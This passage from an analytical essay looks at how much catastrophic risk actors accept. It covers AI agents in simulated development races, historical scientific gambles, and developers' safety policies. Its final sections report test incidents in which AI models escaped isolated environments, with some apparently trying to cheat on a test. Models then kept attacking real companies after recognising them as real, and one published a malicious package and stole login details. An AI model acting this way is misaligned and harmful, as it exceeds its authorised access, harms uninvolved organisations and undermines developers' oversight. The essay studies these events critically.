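
Two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, rose by 71.5 and 98.3 points. Of the seven models, Terra was the least likely to choose unsafe development for the most cautious executive and among the most likely to choose it for the boldest.

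The contrast with people, whose measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference, is striking, but the comparison is not quite like for like. People had their existing attitudes measured and then played as they wished. The AI agents were given a description of how bold their executive was, in a game with only one risky option, which comes close to telling them what to choose. People might also have changed their behaviour a great deal if told to act for a daring boss.

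Pham and colleagues therefore treat the description as a strong instruction and don't infer that the models have stable risk preferences of their own. That difference may hardly matter to a principal who wants to gamble, since the principal needs the agent to act boldly whether or not it has a stable preference for risk. These results suggest that a sentence or so of instruction may be enough to make an agent's decisions reflect its principal's appetite for risk.

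Falling behind had no consistent effect on the agents. Without a description, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often in last place (33%) than in the lead (20%), as the study of people would suggest. With a bold executive, it did so less often in last place (50%) than in the lead (63%). Pham and colleagues think this reversal may occur because agents that choose unsafe development move faster and so end up in front. GPT-5.4-nano's choices followed the description and varied little with its position.

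### Whether the agents weigh the odds

To represent a principal's risk tolerance faithfully, an agent has to estimate the probability of catastrophe and compare it with the principal's limit. An agent that simply becomes bolder when told its principal is bold might take risks the principal would not accept.

Some of the models didn't seem to respond to the level of risk. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 12% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 14% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 57% of the time at both levels. Gemini 3 Flash was more sensitive, with its rate falling from 100% to 54%. Claude Opus 5 was the most sensitive, choosing unsafe development almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

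The same wording can therefore lead to very different gambles. Two companies with equally cautious executives might run different risks because they use different models, and neither might notice. Differences between models add to the differences between principals, making it more likely that some actor takes an extreme risk.

Principals who use the same model and give it no instructions about risk all get its default behaviour. People's choices varied widely, whereas most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour. When Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds into eleven common patterns, people's games fell into all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If many principals relied on one model, their misjudgements would probably be similar, so the unilateralist's curse would involve fewer separate judgements. A single default, chosen by one developer, could also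 affect the risk that thousands of principals take.

It is also unclear whether the agents understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Showing it the result of the relevant arithmetic raised its overall accuracy from 52% to 76%.

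The model's choices could also depend on irrelevant details. In another test, the researchers replaced the words for safe and unsafe development with the letters P and Q, and set the same game in several stories. When P meant safe, changing the story changed how often the model chose unsafe development by up to 34 percentage points, but when Q meant safe, the story made no difference. The model failed a comprehension check for this version as well.

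The comprehension results cover only Qwen2.5-7B, which is much weaker than Claude Opus 5 and wasn't one of the models that received the six descriptions. Its mistakes therefore don't show that those models were confused. But a model that acted on the description of its executive without understanding the race would produce much the same increase. More capable models should find the arithmetic easy, which would make them better at respecting any limit on risk their principal set and at finding the gambles a bold principal would want.

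A better test would give agents a numerical limit, such as never accepting more than a 1% chance of a setback, and vary the true odds to see whether they kept to it. The setback would also need to affect every company. In the existing game, a bold agent risks only its own company's earnings, and its executive might reasonably want it to. An agent told that the same gamble could destroy its rivals might refuse, whatever its executive preferred. Whether it should refuse is a separate question about whose attitude to risk an agent ought to follow.

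## Past cases in which a few people took a risk for everyone

Players in the laboratory races could lose a few pounds at most, but scientists have sometimes had to decide whether to do something that they or their critics feared might kill millions of people, or everyone. Four well-documented examples are the first atomic test, a particle collider, experiments that made bird flu spread through the air, and the synthesis of a relative of smallpox. In each case, a small group could go ahead without asking most of the people it might endanger.

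### The first atomic test

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller noticed that an atomic explosion would produce heat without precedent on Earth. This heat might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who led Teller's group, took the worry to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that this could not happen. The United States tested the bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, under the code name Trinity.

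The only figure for the risk that anyone was willing to accept is doubtful. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of a conversation with Compton. According to the passage quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and calculation put it slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later wrote that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* adds that Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton.

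The physicist Adrian Kent disagrees that the story was a misunderstanding. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), he argues that Compton would surely have corrected such a damaging story if it were false, although no meaningful calculation could have produced that number. When Kent asked Bethe about the number through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up.

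If Compton really would have accepted a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, he would have accepted an expected 7,000 deaths from one test, since about 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945. But he also told Buck that it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, which suggests he would tolerate almost no risk. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so the original reason for taking such a risk was gone.

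Bethe was right about the physics, but those deciding in 1945 also had to allow for a mistake in the calculations. With a 1% chance of a serious flaw, the total risk would stay below Compton's limit only if the chance of ignition, given a flaw, was below 3 in 10,000. Ord doubts that anyone could have been 99% sure. In Castle Bravo, a 1954 hydrogen bomb test, the bomb exploded with three times the predicted force because scientists at the same laboratory had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. They had spent much longer on that calculation than on the ignition one and knew more about fusion by then.

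Wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review of the ignition problem, and the scientists had reasons to want a reassuring answer. Ord suggests that the project could at least have asked one team to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. People living near the site also faced the more ordinary danger of radiation. Records described by the National Security Archive show that the Army was ready to evacuate several hundred of them, with a press release that would have falsely blamed gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump.

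The scientists don't seem to have misjudged the danger, and they would have died with everyone else. The more serious complaint is that a handful of people in one country decided for the whole world how much risk was acceptable and what standard of proof was enough. American restraint might not have removed the danger, because Germany would have faced the same question if it had built a bomb.

### The collider and the value of a small probability

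In 2000, Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, started up a machine that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Some people feared it might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would absorb ordinary matter until it consumed the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think such particles could not exist or could not form in the machine.

Two groups of physicists also used observations to calculate upper limits on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon still exists and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. The review that Brookhaven commissioned gave several limits, depending on its assumptions. The weakest was 1 in 10,000, which the review said still left "a comfortable margin of error". The second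 group's main limit was 1 in 50 million.

Kent objects that these numbers stop looking small once they are multiplied by the number of people who would die. The table shows the results for both groups' limits, Compton's figure and a British safety rule on nuclear waste.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton's reported limit, for one test | 3 in a million | 2.3 billion | 7,000 |
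| Brookhaven review's weakest limit, over ten years | 1 in 10,000 | 6 billion | 600,000 |
| The same limit after revision | 1 in 100,000 | 6 billion | 60,000 |
| Second group's main limit, over ten years | 1 in 50 million | 6 billion | 120 |
| British nuclear waste rule, for one year | 1 in a million | about 5 | 0.000005 |

The collider figures are upper limits, and the true risk may well have been zero. Kent asks whether the limits were reassuring on their own, as both groups at first suggested. He argues that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. If society is averse to risk, and each additional death is at least as bad as the one before, then a 1-in-50-million chance of killing six billion people is at least as bad as 120 certain deaths. The head of a safety panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, called it "absurd" to multiply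 the limit by the world's population.

The last row leads to a much stricter standard. If a waste site may impose at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing five people, the equivalent limit for killing six billion is about one in 10¹⁵ per year. The second group's limit was about two million times higher. Kent then includes future generations. A population of ten billion, with each person living a hundred years, would add up to 10¹⁷ lives over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, which lowers the acceptable risk to about one in 10²² per year.

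I doubt that anyone could show that a risk was that low, since the chance of an error in the argument would be far greater than the risk itself. Applied literally, the rule might forbid any experiment that someone could imagine causing a disaster. Kent calls this worry premature, because more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have greatly reduced the upper limits on the collider's risk. He also concedes that his comparison with radiation rules leaves out the benefits of physics. That objection is harder to make against the comparison with 120 certain deaths, which is about what people would accept for those same benefits.

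The collider's result on an ordinary safety test also depends on whether the test measures each person's risk or total expected deaths. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, reports that US regulators often act against a private company when there is a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. At the second group's limit, the collider's risk to each person was fifty times smaller than that, so it would pass a test of individual risk but fail a test of total expected deaths. The two measures diverge less for most hazards, because few people are exposed.

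Some officials and physicists preferred what Kent calls the asteroid test, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replies that an unavoidable danger doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. The owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year couldn't defend it by pointing out that many more die of old age.

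Both groups also misread their own results. The second group said that its limit made it safe to run the collider for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of 1 in 50 million per run, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be 63%. Kent thinks the Brookhaven reviewers may have made a related mistake. Although the Moon's survival is overwhelming evidence against a near-certain catastrophe, it is weak evidence against a small risk, because the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving until now if the risk from the collider were at the review's stated limit.

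After Kent criticised their reassuring comments, the reviewers withdrew them and said they relied on the theoretical arguments instead. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new approval on that basis. The collider ran without incident, and Johnson found that the laboratory later upgraded it and extended its programme without a new safety assessment.

Misjudgement of the evidence seems the best explanation here, since nobody involved argued openly for accepting a 1-in-10,000 risk of ending the world. But the laboratory that wanted the experiment also chose the people who assessed it. Johnson argues that US law does little to correct this. Agencies are immune from most lawsuits, and the statute that allows claims for negligence excludes their discretionary decisions and offers only compensation after the damage. He proposes letting judges review such experiments beforehand, without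 deferring to the agency.

### Bird flu and the disagreement over its risk

The collider's critics and defenders agreed that the risk was probably tiny, but in the dispute over bird flu, experts' estimates of the risk differed by a factor of millions.

In 2012 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, published experiments in which they altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human flu. They wanted to know whether the virus could evolve to cause a human pandemic. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make" (quoted in Selgelid 2016, *Gain-of-Function Research*). Critics feared that the altered viruses might escape from a laboratory or help someone make a weapon.

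Fouchier's institution had approved the work on safety grounds. The US government's biosecurity advisers joined the debate after the virus had been made. They first recommended leaving out the methods, then approved full publication of revised papers.

In a 2015 letter, *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier estimated that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He started from US records in which no virus had infected a laboratory worker in 70,000 person-years. He divided that rate by ten for his laboratory's better equipment and training, then reduced it further for vaccination (65% effective) and antiviral drugs (80%). With ten workers, this gave less than one infection in a million years. He also reduced the chance that an infected worker would pass on the virus by a factor of 100 because vaccinated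 and treated people should shed less virus, another 100 for quarantine, and 2 because the virus was adapted to ferrets.

Fouchier's critics had multiplied a 0.2% annual chance of an infection in each laboratory by a 5% to 60% chance that it would spread. The resulting chance of an infection that spreads is 0.01% to 0.12% per laboratory per year, more than three million times his figure.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of many safeguards works only if the safeguards fail independently. Drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, both would fail at once, and the risk would be about fifty times Fouchier's figure with his other assumptions unchanged. His starting infection rate is also open to dispute, because many people with access to a laboratory spend little time there. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies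 on influenza virus transmission between ferrets"*, preferred records from US government laboratories, which had three infections in 634,500 hours of high-containment work. That is about a 1% chance per full-time year, roughly 700 times Fouchier's starting rate. Together the two changes reduce 33 billion years to about one million. That would still be a low risk for one laboratory, but the estimate is too sensitive to these two inputs to rely on heavily.

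After accidents with other pathogens in government laboratories, the US government paused funding for such experiments in 2014. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* that the government then hired their firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this research in the United States would start a pandemic, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017). It also estimated that a laboratory outbreak of ordinary pandemic flu could kill between 4 and 80 million people. If a pandemic from this research killed as many, the expected number of deaths would be between 80 and 80,000 a year.

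The risk also depends on how many laboratories do the work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) cites a count of 14 laboratories doing this kind of bird flu research in 2017. At the critics' rates, the chance of at least one escape that spreads would be between 3% and 29% over twenty years. Fouchier recommended restarting the research only in laboratories with precautions comparable to his, but he couldn't impose them on anyone who repeated his experiment.

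Fouchier argued that the risk was negligible, so if the critics are right, he misjudged it. He disclosed funding for this research and a patent on a related technique, but that doesn't show that either influenced his estimate. Some of the disagreement was about values. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) invoked the Nuremberg Code, which requires an experiment that endangers human life to offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method could provide. Fouchier compared the risk with that of natural pandemics, which occur about every thirty years. This is the asteroid test again, and Kent's reply applies here too.

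The altered viruses are not known to have escaped. The case is unusual because outsiders managed to interrupt the research. Flu researchers observed a voluntary moratorium from January 2012 to February 2013. American microbiologists had similarly stopped some genetic engineering in 1974, until a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety guidelines the following year. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* (2013) notes that US health agencies had paid for both teams' work. That gave the funding pause its force, though a privately funded laboratory could have carried on.

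### Horsepox and a risk with no number

David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta used private money to synthesize horsepox, a virus that doesn't infect people but is closely related to smallpox. In January 2018 they published how they had built it from manufactured DNA. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it, and only two laboratories are allowed to keep it. Inglesby (2018) argues in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm* that the horsepox paper makes it easier to get around that restriction by making smallpox from scratch.

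The scientists gave no probability of disaster. In their reply to critics, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), Noyce and Evans wrote, "The risk seems clear, if unquantifiable." They thought their original paper added little to that risk, since experts could already work out the method from published research, and others would still need rare skills and equipment. They also expected the technique to help develop vaccines and cancer treatments.

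Noyce and Evans consulted more people than the scientists at Trinity did. Their university approved the project, they took legal advice, and four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. But these bodies were all in one country, and Evans thought the authorities might not have fully appreciated the significance of the work. He sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. He and Noyce say they had told the organisation of their research interests, but Inglesby reports that the committee heard about the experiment only after it was finished.

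The official reviews also concentrated on whether the virus might escape from a laboratory, which university safety officers can judge, but the main risk came from the information. By the time anyone outside could object, the only decision left was whether to publish. Inglesby points out that publication takes just one willing journal, so the unilateralist's curse applies to editors as well.

The biotechnology company Tonix Pharmaceuticals had funded the horsepox synthesis in the hope of selling a safer smallpox vaccine. *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* (Koblentz, 2018) found that the scientific case for that vaccine was weak and the business case weaker. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later said it would have shared its own horsepox strain, so the company could have pursued a vaccine without the synthesis. Noyce and Evans explained that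 making the virus themselves also gave them "commercial freedom to operate".

Of the four cases, this one comes closest to people putting everyone else at risk for their own gain. The scientists may have judged the danger correctly, and the paper may have done little harm. Nobody can tell yet, because the method will be available for as long as smallpox could do damage.

### Whether acting alone has mostly been good

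None of the four gambles is known to have ended in disaster. People who favour bold action can also point to many occasions when somebody defied the majority and was right. Bostrom and colleagues, who proposed the principle of conformity, admit that it is "not at all clear" that following it throughout history would have made things better. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands.

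Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that the principle might not have required Ellsberg to keep quiet if the imagined vote had included outsiders, many of whom might have wanted the papers released. One commenter on the forum post observes that in their model everybody wants the common good, whereas many of the officials who kept quiet had been involved in what the papers exposed.

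A more basic difference is who bore the risk. Tubman and Schindler risked mainly their own lives to free people whom others were harming. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors would have washed their hands unnecessarily and then stopped. A good record for acts like these is little evidence about acts that endanger everyone and can't be undone.

A long run of successes can also hide a bad policy. Suppose that acting alone brings a gain of 1 on 999 occasions out of 1,000 and a loss of 10,000 on the other. After a hundred such acts there is a 90% chance that nothing has gone wrong, even though each act loses 9 on average. A rare loss of this kind did occur in Australia after Thomas Austin, a landowner, released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859. He reportedly said that they "could do little harm", but they destroyed large areas of farmland. Australians survived to learn from the mistake, which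 would be impossible after human extinction.

Survival is weak evidence of safety even without that problem. If four gambles each carried a 10% risk of extinction, people would still survive all four 66% of the time. To be 95% confident from experience alone that a gamble's risk is below one in a million, people would have to survive it about three million times. If a thousand planets each took those four gambles, about 656 would still be inhabited, and the inhabitants of each would have seen every gamble succeed.

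Better evidence comes from failures that people would survive to observe. The second group of collider physicists looked at distant stars, whose destruction would have been visible from Earth. Castle Bravo showed how badly expert calculations about fusion could go wrong. For pathogens, *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists more than fifty documented accidental exposures between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a British laboratory and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Asia. These exposures caused few deaths, but they show that containment fails, even though no laboratory-made H5N1 pandemic has occurred.

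The historical objection still has some force. Another commenter on the forum post said that technology had entered a different phase, and someone replied that every age could have made the same claim. A third commenter pointed out that committees often decide badly too. A rule that discouraged all independent action would have stopped Semmelweis as well as Austin, so it makes sense to reserve the principle of conformity for acts that nobody can undo.

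## The risks AI developers accept and the public's view

Compton reportedly set a limit of three in a million on the chance of catastrophe from the first atomic test. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long policies on catastrophic risk, covering the model abilities that would worry them and the precautions they would take. But neither company names a probability of catastrophe that it would refuse to exceed. Outsiders have to use the wording of these policies, the leaders' statements and the companies' actions to infer how much risk the developers accept.

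Developers matter here because few other actors can endanger everyone. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) describes how Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for groups that both wanted to destroy the world and had the means to do it, and found none. FJehn concludes that human-made risk comes mostly from large institutions, which keep the profits while the public bears the possible losses. If that is right, Christiano was wrong to worry more about malice than recklessness, at least for now.

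### What the developers rule out

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tests its models for dangerous abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" ability creates a new kind of danger, for example by speeding up AI research fivefold for several months. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

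These thresholds measure what a model can do. Two people could agree that a model has High ability and a one-in-a-thousand remaining risk of severe harm, yet disagree about whether that risk is low enough. The phrase *sufficiently minimize* doesn't set a limit. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it has to be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

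OpenAI wrote a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. It covers much smaller disasters, starting at about 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. OpenAI writes that it estimates the probability of several kinds of harm and won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels". The company may well have a numerical limit in mind, but nobody outside can check a model against it.

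Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for the worst outcomes, such as threats to human existence. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends an industry-wide standard under which each developer should make a "strong argument" that its models won't cause such outcomes. Anthropic concedes that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument. It also promises to publish a report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and says it wants them to do the world more good than harm.

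Even if Anthropic weighs everyone's losses, unlike the indifferent owner in the hundred-principal example, it could still accept a very large risk. In Jones's model, a society that counts all its members and has logarithmic utility accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for faster growth.

The people who make these decisions mostly work for the developer. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy decide, then inform the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also commission an outside review when it leaves important information out of the public version of a report on its most capable models. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they can't stop a release. Similarly,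 Brookhaven chose the physicists who assessed its collider.

The other large American developers had comparable policies in 2025. Meta said it would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk, and Google DeepMind listed abilities that would call for stronger security. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, did set numerical limits, including that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in a test of honesty under pressure. But that limit applies only to a test score, and a model that passes could carry almost any risk of catastrophe.

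### Safeguards that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025).

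Rivals' behaviour can affect OpenAI's decisions even when OpenAI doesn't invoke this clause. When judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's safety group considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from models that other companies have already deployed.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 policy had a looser condition, under which the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

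Anthropic moved in the same direction a year later. Its first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a plan it will follow regardless of what other developers do, and a more demanding set of recommendations it does not promise to follow alone. Semafor reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

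What Anthropic now promises depends on the state of the competition. The table covers models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| Every rival that has or will soon have one can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay if necessary |
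| At least one such rival cannot make that argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other situations, and it now says it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but this is only a statement of intent. One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from its firmest promise, no matter how many others are careful.

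Anthropic's reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If one paused while the rest carried on, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Tan makes a similar assumption, that a rival will build something equally dangerous anyway. Anthropic also says the situation it fears had not yet arisen, so it dropped the commitment before any rival had forced it to choose.

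Such policies could raise the total risk substantially. Suppose one of five developers runs a 10% risk of catastrophe and the other four would each otherwise run 0.1%. If the risks are independent, the total is 10.4%. If the careful four relax until each runs 9%, which is still safer than the worst, the total rises to 38%. A rule that each developer must be more protective than its least careful rival therefore permits nearly all of the increase in risk that would occur if the four matched that rival.

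OpenAI's other condition, that the overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would rule this out if OpenAI applied it strictly, because the first of the four to relax would add about eight percentage points to the risk. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and it doesn't define "meaningfully". Twenty relaxations that each created a 0.5% risk might look negligible individually, yet together they would create a risk of almost 10%.

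Such a clause is easier to justify for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusal to provide it achieves little. Loss of control is different, because a second model that might escape adds to the danger from the first. OpenAI's clause covers weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, and relaxing safeguards is hardest to justify for self-improvement.

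Anthropic has adopted rules that should make it harder for the company to follow a careless rival quietly. If it relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the trust must both approve. If it uses that argument when it judges the industry's total risk to be high, it must also publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

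### Leaders' estimates and their decisions

Some company leaders have been more specific about the risk than their companies' policies. Amodei said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". In October 2024, Elon Musk, who founded xAI, put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%. Hassabis declined to give a number in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but said the risk was definitely not zero. All three have kept building more capable models.

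Amodei's 25% estimate doesn't show that his risk tolerance is at least 25%, even if "really, really badly" means a catastrophe that nobody recovers from. His figure is for the total risk, while an actor's risk tolerance concerns the risk that its own decision adds. A leader who thinks the total is 25% if the company continues and 26% if it withdraws can continue without tolerating any extra risk. One who thinks the total would fall to 20% if the company withdrew is accepting five percentage points of added risk by continuing. The leaders' public estimates don't include the risk if their own company withdrew, which is needed to work out how much added risk they are accepting.

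The estimates don't confirm Growiec and Prettner's suggestion that the heads of AI companies are unusually willing to take existential risks. They would fit equally well if these people were ordinarily cautious but each believed that the world is safer with their own company in the lead, which is the belief behind Tan's saviour premium.

Amodei and Hassabis both said in January 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace if everyone slowed down, and Anthropic has since said that it supports "a coordinated, verifiable approach to pacing" AI development. These statements fit the view that competition explains developers' decisions better than a taste for risk does, but they require little sacrifice while no agreement is on offer. A leader who signed a binding limit, or who held back while a rival was close, would provide much better evidence.

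OpenAI faced a decision of this kind in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it was developing. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a brief instruction. OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the activities that fell short of its new security controls, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and continued with the rest.

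OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out an ability. That weakens any argument that it had to find the ability before its rule applied. OpenAI could also argue that the new controls were the safeguards its rule called for, although it didn't say in the announcement that they met a Critical standard. Even so, someone who had read the rule in 2025 would probably have expected a fuller stop. The announced response to a new danger may be sensible, but it also shows how much room for judgement a company has when it interprets its own rule.

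### Tests that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had been trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to Fortune (2026). Other developers then checked their records or faced questions from the press, which revealed that models from Anthropic, Meta and Google had also entered real organisations' systems.

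Anthropic has published the most detail. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it reported searching 141,006 test runs and finding six in which Claude had gained access to outside systems, affecting three organisations. Claude's task in the tests was to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

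In four of the runs, a real company happened to share a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or operational data. In all four runs, it identified the system as real and continued the attack.

In another test, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address to open an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for money to buy a phone number, failed, and found a free email service instead. It then uploaded a malicious package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used login details it stole there to get further into the company's systems.

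An unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets, attacked the third organisation. It stopped when it worked out that its target was real. But when Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The same September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and changed Anthropic's explanation. In July the company had described the break-ins as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless, by which it meant willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when Anthropic edited the record to make it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped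 only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the episode, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

Meta's case was similar. A spokesperson quoted by Gold, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, said that Irregular, an outside testing company, had mistakenly given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access through a configuration error. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by repeatedly guessing passwords. Google confirmed this only in September, according to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026). Google said that Gemini had stopped when it found that the companies were real, that they had suffered no damage, and that it didn't consider the behaviour misalignment. Anthropic's first assessment was similarly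 mild, which is a reason to wait for a fuller investigation before accepting Google's.

Irregular had also built the tests in Anthropic's first three incidents and reportedly ran Google's tests. Three competing developers therefore used the same contractor, and they seem to have been affected by much the same mistake. Models that treat each developer's risk as independent leave out shared faults like this one, which can make several developers fail within months of each other.

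In Anthropic's first search, about one in 23,500 runs went wrong. Anthropic had carried out more than 140,000 runs, so about six went wrong, even though the risk from any single run might have seemed negligible.

None of the affected organisations had agreed to take part. The first two that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, which dated back as far as April, so they could not have protected themselves or asked for compensation. The benefits went instead to Anthropic, which learned what its models could do, and possibly to the public, through safer releases later.

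These incidents are better evidence of misjudgement than of high risk tolerance, because Anthropic and Irregular didn't know that the connection was open. Anthropic chose to run the models without their usual protections against hacking, which is normal in such tests. It admits that checking the connections or watching the runs live could have revealed the problem sooner. The British government's AI Security Institute took a more deliberate risk in a separate test by giving Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

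The damage was small, and nobody has suggested that these tests came close to a catastrophe. But they exposed outsiders to a risk that a developer had neither measured nor told them about. The incidents came to light because OpenAI published its own failure, which led Anthropic to look for similar ones; a policy document would not have revealed them.

### What risk the public would accept

Polls about AI usually ask whether people are worried or whether development is too fast, which reveals little about how much risk they would accept. A very worried person might still accept a 5% chance of disaster in exchange for a cure for cancer. Someone else might be calm only because they think the chance is close to zero, and might be furious to learn that it was 1%. The surveys of AI researchers that Roussel and colleagues used have a similar limitation, because researchers can forecast catastrophe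 without indicating whether they think the risk is worth taking.

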